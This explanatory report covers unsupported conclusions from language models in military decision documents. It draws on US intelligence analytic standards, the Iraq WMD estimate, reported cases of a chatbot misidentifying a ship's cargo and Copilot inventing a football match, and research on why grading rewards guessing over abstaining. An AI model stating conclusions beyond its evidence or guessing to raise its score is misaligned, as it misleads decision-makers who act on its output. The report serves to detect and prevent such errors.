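# Unsupported conclusions from language models in military decision documents: causes, detection and prevention

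## What decision documents are and when a conclusion counts as supported

A decision document is a written product that a commander or official acts on, such as an intelligence report, staff estimate, planning brief or target file. Military staffs now draft some of these documents with language models, which write by producing likely next words. The models' prose reads equally well whether or not the evidence supports it, so an unsupported conclusion can reach a commander in what looks like a finished document.

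An unsupported conclusion is a judgment stated more strongly than the cited or available information justifies, even if it turns out to be true. Human analysts wrote many such conclusions before language models existed, and one notorious set of them strongly influenced the rules that now govern US intelligence writing.

### From a radio message to a commander's decision

In an invented example, a reconnaissance patrol watches a river for one night and radios that eleven loaded supply trucks crossed a road bridge heading north. That message is the raw report, which records what somebody saw, where and when.

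At headquarters, an analyst uses the message in an intelligence report, from which the rest of the staff learn what the enemy has and is doing. The analyst writes that the bridge is open to military traffic. A senior analyst reviews the draft, finds nothing odd in it and releases it. From then on, most readers will see the report but not the radio message.

Each staff section also keeps a running estimate, an assessment of the situation from its own perspective that it updates as news comes in. The engineers read the intelligence report and record in their estimate that the bridge can carry heavy vehicles. Planners use that estimate in the planning brief, which gives the commander several courses of action (alternative plans) and usually recommends one. In the second course of action, a tank battalion crosses the bridge before dawn. The same entry could also end up in a target file, which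 records what a target is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and what a strike might destroy nearby. That file would describe the bridge as a crossing for enemy armor, which is a reason to bomb it.

The commander chooses the second course of action. A loaded supply truck weighs perhaps 20 tons and a modern tank more than 60. Each writer made the previous writer's wording slightly more general, without lying or guessing wildly. The commander, who had the least time to trace the claim back, received the strongest version.

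### The Iraq estimate of 2002

Something similar happened without a language model in October 2002, when the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004), such an estimate is supposed to be the agencies' most authoritative assessment of a subject. The agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and had resumed producing chemical weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence of a revived nuclear program or of mobile plants, and no credible sign of new chemical production.

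The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry, traces the claim about mobile plants step by step. Nearly all the information came from one man, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. Defense Department collectors failed to vet him. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave his stories too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed. After the estimate came out, serious doubts about Curveball arose inside the agencies, but nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the United Nations Security Council.

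The nuclear judgment failed for a different reason. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, but most agencies drew a faulty inference from this. They reasoned that the tubes could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. They set aside the fact that the tubes matched, in dimensions and material, those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated the explanation as a cover story. By then, as the WMD Commission observed, analysts were counting both confirming and contradicting facts as support for their theory.

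In the covering letter to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the WMD Commission criticized intelligence agencies for failing to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions rather than good evidence. The commissioners thought it reasonable for analysts to start by suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before.

### The analytic standards

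Congress responded in 2004 with a law that, among other things, required regular checks on the quality of intelligence products. A staff paper traces this requirement to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and to the Iraq estimate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released the paper under the Freedom of Information Act (ODNI, 2024). The requirement became Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), first issued in 2007. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had minor amendments since.

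Analysts distinguish three kinds of statement. Underlying information is what the sources report before anyone interprets it, for example that eleven loaded trucks crossed a bridge. An assumption is a supposition that frames an argument or fills a gap in the information, such as that a bridge which holds a column of trucks will hold a tank. A judgment is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions, in this case that the tank battalion can cross. Analysts must keep information clearly separate from assumptions and judgments. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it openly and explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. In the bridge example, the assumption is never written down, so no reviewer questions it.

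Analysts must also describe their sources, including how a source got the information, what might motivate or bias the source, how old the information is and whether an adversary could have planted it. (A companion directive, ICD 206, has the sourcing rules for individual claims.) These descriptions guard against a problem the WMD Commission found in the President's daily intelligence briefings, where several reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

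For likelihood, analysts must choose from one of two fixed sets of terms, each tied to a percentage range.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
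| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops short of 0 and 100 percent. Planners can also use it to check for overstatement when a conclusion depends on several judgments. Suppose each of three successive judgments about the bridge has a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the one before it is right. Each is "likely" on its own, but the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which is "unlikely" on the scale. A planner who copies the word "likely" from the last judgment has overstated the conclusion, unless other evidence supports it directly.

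Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the basis for that judgment is, including the amount and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. The ODNI staff paper illustrates the approved form with two imaginary countries. The analyst writes that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, then states moderate confidence and the reasons for it in a separate sentence. The paper also gives a nonsensical pairing, in which the invasion is almost certain but confidence is low, even though such a poor basis can't justify "almost certain".

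That second example shows a weakness in the rule. The two measures are hard to keep apart because they depend on the same factors. The staff paper, whose research ran to April 2019, reports that analysts and their readers still confused them after the 2015 revision. Agencies used different criteria for each level, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. The paper proposes that the agencies consider refining confidence levels or replacing them. A reader who sees "moderate confidence" in a document should therefore look for the reasons given after it, since the label alone may convey very little.

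Under the ODNI directive, all judgments should be "effectively supported by relevant intelligence information and coherent reasoning". This is the requirement that matters most for unsupported conclusions. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "effectively". In practice, stronger wording needs stronger evidence, since evidence good enough for "likely" may fall well short of "almost certain". An analyst with a weak case can therefore look for more evidence or choose a weaker word. The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of being wrong.

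ICD 203 binds the intelligence agencies, including the military ones, but it does not cover every document that informs a commander's decision. The engineers' running estimate and the planners' brief are staff work, not intelligence products, though a commander may rely on them just as heavily.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) notes that an analyst can do meticulous, skillful work and be completely wrong, or do careless work and be completely right. Whether a conclusion is supported is separate from whether it is true, and the table below uses the bridge example to show all four combinations. In each cell, the planning brief contains the same sentence, "Tanks can very likely cross."

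| | The tanks can in fact cross | The tanks cannot in fact cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Engineers measured the bridge last week and rated it for 80 tons. The battalion crosses. | Engineers made the same survey, but a flood overnight has undercut a pier. The bridge fails. |
| **Unsupported** | The brief cites only the patrol's sighting of trucks. The bridge happens to be strong, and the battalion crosses. | The brief cites only the patrol's sighting of trucks. The bridge was never strong enough, and it collapses under the first tank. |

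The committee's staff, many of them former analysts, kept the two questions separate. They read the intelligence behind the prewar assessments and tried to disregard postwar discoveries until they had finished. Where an assessment looked unsupported, they asked the agencies for anything further that might support it, and later for anything that contradicted the agencies' analyses. They received more than 30,000 pages in all. Kerr reported that they found the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". That finding would stand even if soldiers had later found a chemical stockpile.

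The unsupported claim in the lower left cell is still a fault, even though the tanks got across. The commander has to decide before anyone knows the column (whether the claim is true), and can check only the row (whether it is supported). If the staff had reported that trucks had crossed and nobody had checked the bridge for tanks, the commander could have sent engineers to look, picked another route, or knowingly accepted the risk. A successful crossing also teaches the staff to treat a truck sighting as enough evidence next time.

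If an analyst or model had been right about bridges 98 times in 100, a commander might reasonably act on its conclusion without seeing any survey. The track record would then be the evidence, and it would have to come from cases like the present one. A brief that relied on that record should state it instead of citing a patrol report about trucks.

### How a language model writes, and what retrieval adds

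A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A large neural network takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that score well with human raters or automatic tests.

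In that cycle, the model assigns probabilities to wordings. If it writes that tanks can very likely cross, it produces "very likely" because those tokens fit the context, and it need not have calculated that the chance is between 80 and 95 percent. Wording that fits the context is often true, since the training text contains much that is true, and current models can also reason at length before answering, search for documents and run code. Even so, generating a sentence does not by itself involve checking it against a source. One result is hallucination, output that states as fact something false or absent from the model's sources. Hallucination is one of several causes of unsupported conclusions.

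The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question, gives the model the best matches, and instructs it to answer from them, often with citations. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, does this with documents that users upload and with material from the web, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The Pentagon promoted the web version, which uses cached Google search results, as a way to prevent hallucinations. Some service members worried that search results would contaminate their answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard*.

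Retrieval gives the model a better source than memory and gives the reader a passage to compare with the sentence. It does not ensure that the passage supports the sentence. If the patrol's message mentions only trucks, a model that has retrieved it can still write that the bridge will carry tanks, and its citation will lead to a real document about the right bridge.

A reviewer also cannot strike out a conclusion just because the source documents do not contain it, since a judgment by definition goes beyond the information under it. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a vice president at the software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans could answer which units will probably face readiness trouble in the next 60 days,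 although no single document held that assessment. Lee was concerned about secrecy, because the answer might be more sensitive than any of the information used to produce it. A reviewer faces a different problem, because no one passage can confirm the answer. The support comes from the combined information and the reasoning, so the decision document has to show both before anyone can check them.

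### How many people use these models

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. More than 2 million people used it in a single week, according to the Pentagon's top AI officer (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, September 24, 2026). That is roughly three in five of the department's service members, civilian employees and contractors, who number between 3 and 3.5 million depending on the official count.

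Use grew quickly, though the earlier figures need to be read with care. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said there had been 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" six months later (DefenseScoop, 2026). The official count from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called, was 1.6 million people who had used the platform at any time in its first six months, so Michael's claim would be right only if nearly all of them logged on daily. The May figures in CDO Magazine, 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, work out at about 44 prompts per person since the launch, or two a week, so many of those people were evidently just trying the platform. The September figure is more informative because it covers a single week. It also came after the platform had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model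 to Google's Gemini at the end of August.

None of these numbers is a count of decision documents. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the models on GenAI.mil are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the Pentagon presented the ChatGPT version as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Much of the output must be memos, slides and award citations. The numbers also exclude classified intelligence reports and target files, because staff who draft those with a model must use other systems.

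Evidence shows that language models already write for decision-makers. *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials have described using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists the battlefield tasks that governments and vendors were proposing for various kinds of AI, including mapping enemy forces, generating courses of action and selecting artillery targets. It urges commanders to ask whether a system's training data substantiates its conclusions. In November 2026, Army captain Ryan Hetrick described at an industry conference a tool his team had built for the White House's World Cup task force. The tool handles spot reports, the short messages people send when they have just seen something happen, and cut the reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according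 to MeriTalk.

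## Reported cases of AI-generated claims reaching decision makers

### The Chinese ship report

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials checked the basis for the report and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The episode became public on September 18, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources.

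Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* is one of the more detailed retellings of the CNN account. An analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report, which circulated among military officials.

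Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is one person's estimate of where a boarding would have led. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted a serious diplomatic incident rather than a war.

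### Where someone could have stopped the claim

Several people handled the claim, and at each step someone could have tested it. The checks in the right-hand column follow from the reported sequence of events and the analytic standards for US intelligence; CNN's sources did not list them.

| Step | What happened | What someone could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest information. | Read the manifest information directly, or ask the headquarters in Hawaii what it showed. |
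| Answer | The chatbot combined several kinds of source and identified the cargo. | Find the item on the manifest and the passage in each source that supported the identification. |
| Drafting | The analyst used AI to put the findings into the standard format. | Mark the identification as a judgment, and state that a chatbot had made it. |
| Release | The report circulated across the military. | Have a second analyst trace the cargo claim back to its sources. |
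| Planning | Forces prepared to intercept and board. | Look for evidence of the cargo that did not come from this report. |
| Last review | Officials examined the intelligence and found the error. | This check worked. |

Nobody has said publicly which of the earlier checks the military ran. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. A reviewer may well have read the draft before release and found nothing odd in it, as the senior analyst did in the bridge example. If so, the military had a review step that failed, and fixing it would take different changes from adding a review where there was none.

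Reformatting a chatbot's answer during drafting adds no evidence, but it changes how readers treat the claim. An officer who sees the answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable. If the chatbot's first answer contained a "possibly", the reformatting could also have removed it, though no published account gives the wording of either version.

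The last review took place when aircraft were reportedly already in the air. According to the published accounts, officials found the fault by examining more closely the intelligence the military already held, so an earlier reader with the same access could probably have found it too.

We can only guess why the analyst didn't look harder. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials told CNN AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Such trust would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. But the sources were speaking of analysts in general, and this analyst's age and workload are not public.

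### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Officials may know, but without that information an outsider can't tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have drawn too strong a conclusion from a real item on the manifest, such as an industrial part with both civilian and nuclear uses, as analysts did with Iraq's aluminum tubes. It might also have attached intelligence about another vessel to this one, or invented the components. The reported facts establish only that the identification was wrong, although many outlets called the error a hallucination and the Maritime Executive wrote that the chatbot made its conclusion up.

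These possibilities call for different remedies. A reader who compared the report with the manifest would catch an invented item almost at once. An overconfident reading of a real item is harder to catch, because the item does appear in the manifest and the reader needs to know something about centrifuges or warheads to see that the report claims more than the item supports.

The tool is also unidentified. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial chatbot or a government system, and a former senior official told the network that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raised the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, without evidence either way. The models on that platform are cleared only for unclassified data, but this chatbot used classified signals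 intelligence, so either the analyst used another system or someone entered classified data into GenAI.mil without authorization.

Accounts differ on how the signals intelligence reached the chatbot. Ynet reports that the system drew on intelligence stored in government databases, while The Indian Express reports in *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* that the analyst fed it in. An analyst who pastes in documents has at least had them on screen, but if software fetched them, the analyst may have released a report based on intercepts no person had read.

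The retellings also differ on the analyst's unit. Most place the analyst at Special Operations Command and say that only the manifest information came from the Pacific headquarters. SC Media's *AI intelligence report falsely identifies weapons on Chinese ship*, which summarizes another outlet's summary of CNN's report, places the analyst at the Pacific headquarters. The two descriptions may be compatible, since that headquarters is part of the wider special operations command. Knowing the unit would show how far the analyst was from the people who knew where the manifest information came from.

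### How the story changed as outlets retold it

Other changes are less serious. Ynet credited all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the aircraft, while Israel National News credited two. The Indian Express and TechRadar attributed the two widely quoted remarks to two different people, which makes the story look better corroborated than it is. TechRadar's headline changed the military to the US Army and the components to "nuclear arms on board". *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) carried a summary line saying that the US nearly attacked the ship, although the sources had described plans to intercept and board it. The Maritime Executive added that the ship continued on its commercial voyage. This is likely, since nobody boarded it, but the other retellings do not mention it.

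None of these changes is large. They resemble those in the bridge example, and people can make them without a language model. The accounts also all come from one article, so a reader who finds the ship story in a dozen outlets has found one report by two journalists. Even CNN's four sources may not be independent, since the public can't tell whether each saw events firsthand or heard about them at the same meeting.

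The core of the account is still fairly credible because four people described the interception, the details are specific, and the Pentagon has had the chance to deny it.

### The official response

The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not answer CNN's questions. An official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, and that it was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". This statement neither confirms nor denies the episode. If "inputs" means raw information, verifying them would not have been enough, because the error was in what the chatbot concluded from the manifest, and nobody has suggested that the manifest was false.

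CNN's sources described a decentralized effort with no single standard for how officials check AI output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Pentagon office assigned in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI was also short-staffed, with only three of its 10 authorized positions filled as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

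Democratic senators Mark Warner (Intelligence Committee), Jack Reed (Armed Services Committee) and Chris Coons (defense appropriations subcommittee) then wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Gulf News reported that they asked for the departments' inspectors general to get unrestricted access to investigate the aborted operation against the ship and a US strike in Minab, Iran. They also wanted investigators to find out whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed, and to make more of their findings public.

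In their letter, the senators cited public reports and wrote of a "potential" hallucination, so the letter is not a second source for the ship story. Gulf News noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. The senators also demanded the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the draft, the chatbot's answer and the intelligence behind it.

They also wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Reviewers cannot guarantee this, but they can check whether a judgment has the support that the existing intelligence directive requires. Under that test, an inspector general would ask what information the analyst and any reviewers had when the report went out.

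Warner will soon be better placed to press for an answer, because by November 19 he was the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). The bill he was promoting that month would require companies to disclose AI-related risks, but it would not obviously cover an analyst drafting a report with a chatbot.

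China's state-run Global Times covered the story two days after CNN. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, took the facts from CNN and quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, on the danger of putting speed before verification.

### The football match that never took place

A British police case is much better documented publicly, because the false claim concerned a public event and Parliament questioned the police about it. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which includes the city council and the police, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on November 6. West Midlands Police had assessed the match as high risk, and its evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took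 place.

In early January 2026, Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that his force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from a Google search. On January 12 he wrote to the committee to apologize and say that the mistake had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He wrote that he had learned this only the previous Friday.

Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the Home Secretary his findings two days later. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies he identified. The force had also overstated the disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam and the number of Dutch officers deployed. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning the force had favored evidence for a conclusion it already leaned toward. He did not find that antisemitism had driven the advice. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost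 confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

The chatbot's error only partly explains why the supporters were banned. Without the West Ham match, the assessment would still have contained the claims about Amsterdam, and the force would still have been leaning toward a ban. The chatbot supplied a false detail that fitted that view, and nobody questioned it. CIA analysts treated Curveball's stories about mobile weapons plants in much the same way. Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error in a minute or two, but a cargo claim based on classified intercepts is much harder to check.

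Guildford's correction also suggests that such errors are hard to count. Months after the decision, when a parliamentary committee was asking questions, the head of the force gave the wrong origin for the claim. He said he had believed his answer was true. Once an officer has copied a chatbot's answer into a document, the text doesn't show where it came from, so an organization that keeps no record of how its staff drafted the document may sincerely but wrongly deny that AI was involved.

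### The school in Minab

The other incident in the senators' letter was far deadlier, and AI's role in it is much less clear. An American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* (Particle.news) puts the toll at about 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

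Critics blamed AI for the strike within days. They had some reason to suspect it, because targeting software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post account cited by Military Times. Admiral Brad Cooper said that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, but insisted that humans had approved the strike.

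The evidence reported so far points to outdated data. People who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school. According to Particle.news, the agency's database still listed the building as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. The senators, by contrast, cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographic data. Both accounts could be accurate, because software that reads an outdated entry will pass on the human error in it.

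The strike, the school and the general use of AI tools in the campaign are reasonably well established. The claim that a database entry was stale comes from preliminary findings that unnamed sources made public. It remains unclear whether software put this building on a target list and whether a person verified it before the strike. Nothing reported so far indicates that a language model wrote a false sentence about the school.

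In the ship case, the chatbot apparently drew a wrong conclusion from sound information about a manifest, whereas at Minab the conclusion seems to have followed from a database entry that was itself wrong. A reviewer who compared the target file with its cited source would have found that the two agreed. Catching the error required checking the entry's age or looking at a recent image of the building. The intelligence directive requires analysts to describe the age of their information to prevent this kind of failure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. In The Decoder's account, taken from the Los Angeles Times, he also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades. There may therefore have been few people left to do the verifying.

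### From single cases to a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot's false claim can affect an official decision. The ship and football match cases show that a person can put such a claim into an official document, which can then contribute to a decision to move aircraft or keep supporters out of a stadium.

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many documents analysts draft with AI or what share of the errors reviewers catch. Suppose analysts put 10,000 cargo questions to chatbots in a year, and one error comes to light. That case suggests about two errors in total (1 in 5,000) if reviewers catch half of all errors, but about fifty (1 in 200) if they catch one in fifty. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no count. This makes it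 less likely that the ship report was an isolated case, but doesn't make the rate any less uncertain.

The errors that reach the news are also unrepresentative. When an analyst spots a wrong cargo and deletes it, the error goes unreported, so there is little public record of successful checking. The ship error made the news because officials caught it only after boarding teams and aircrews were involved, and even then it took months to become public. It would probably also have become public if the boarding had gone ahead and found no nuclear components.

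A false clearance is much harder to discover than a false alarm. If a chatbot had wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons components, nobody would have prepared a boarding party or had a reason to reopen the file. Secrecy hides more errors, because outsiders can't check an intercept the way they can look up a football fixture. People also underestimate AI's role, as West Midlands Police did when it first blamed Google, and overestimate it, as critics of the Minab strike did when they first blamed AI.

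A count of news stories could therefore be too low or, for some kinds of error, too high. To measure the rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of AI-assisted documents, including those nobody has complained about, and trace their claims to the sources.

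## Theory: why a model states conclusions that its evidence does not support

Nobody has published a random sample of that kind, but there is good reason to expect certain errors from the way developers train and test language models. Some causes exist before the model receives a military document, and others come from the user's question.

### Why polish is weak evidence of support

During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a text. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This penalty is the same whether the writer had strong evidence or none.

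A network lowers the penalty by learning patterns that recur in its training text. Intelligence reports share headings, stock phrases and a measured tone, but the evidence differs from report to report, and much of it never appears in the text. The network can therefore learn the style of these reports without learning what justified any one conclusion.

Good writing is evidence of support only if supported drafts are well written more often than unsupported ones. Suppose 90 percent of an analyst's supported drafts are well written, but only 45 percent of the unsupported ones are. Seeing that a draft is well written then doubles the odds that the analyst had support. If 99 percent of a model's drafts are well written whether or not they are supported, good writing does not change the odds.

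### From recognizing errors to making them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains none. It extends an earlier result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and connects a model's errors in writing to the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

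Take all the plausible texts a model might produce and divide them into valid texts and errors. Build a test in which half the items come from valid training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test. It counts a text as valid if the probability it gives that text is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

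The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if scaling the probabilities of all these texts up or down would lower the penalty, training would normally have done so already.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the valid ones that make up half the test, so its error rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, also 99.7 percent.

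The hardest facts for a model to get right are those that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues used an estimator devised by Alan Turing to set a lower bound on the error rate for these facts. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts corrections that shrink as the training data grow. With perfect calibration, the bound is about 19 percent for a billion examples but under 8 percent for a million.

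Models rarely get national capitals wrong because these appear often in the training text. A bridge's load rating may appear once or never, and the cargo loaded onto a ship yesterday cannot appear. Repetition doesn't always prevent errors, however. Models have often invented book and article references, although publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, suggested that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

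The theorem applies to any chosen set of errors, so one could count as an error every conclusion that the documents in the prompt do not support, even if it is true. The inequality would still hold, but it would imply many errors only if the model were bad at telling supported conclusions from unsupported ones, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem also assumes error-free training text. Real training text must contain many unsupported conclusions, so the true error rate could be higher than the bound.

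### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues had earlier offered a proof that every language model must hallucinate. Cossio (2025) explains in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that the proof uses diagonalization, a technique from the theory of computation. The proof lists the successive versions of a model during training, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first version's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second version's, and so on. Every version therefore gets at least one question wrong.

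This proves that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly. It doesn't establish how often a model errs on questions about bridges, because the questions and answers in the proof are chosen to defeat the model. It also allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid, and point out that anyone could use a database and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, provided it declined everything else. The two results are compatible because a model has to fail on some questions, but it can fail by abstention (declining to answer because it lacks grounds) instead of by stating something false.

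The 2025 bound contains δ, so it might seem not to apply to a badly calibrated model. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found a more basic condition, a model's tendency to produce output that is not in its training data. Any model that hallucinates has this tendency, and a model that has it will hallucinate with high probability. This is a difficulty for report drafting because a model that could only repeat its training text would be useless to a staff.

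### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further and compare versions on standard tests. Most of these tests award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right raises the expected score.

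Kalai and colleagues proposed charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies this to a model with a 60 percent chance of identifying a cargo correctly.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
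|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2.) A threshold of 0.9 suits a decision where a wrong identification does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Boarding a foreign ship may well be such a decision, but sending a drone to look at it isn't.

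Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen o4-mini, the worse model for an intelligence staff.

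In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer and the graders applied it, the safeguard improved every model's score. Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

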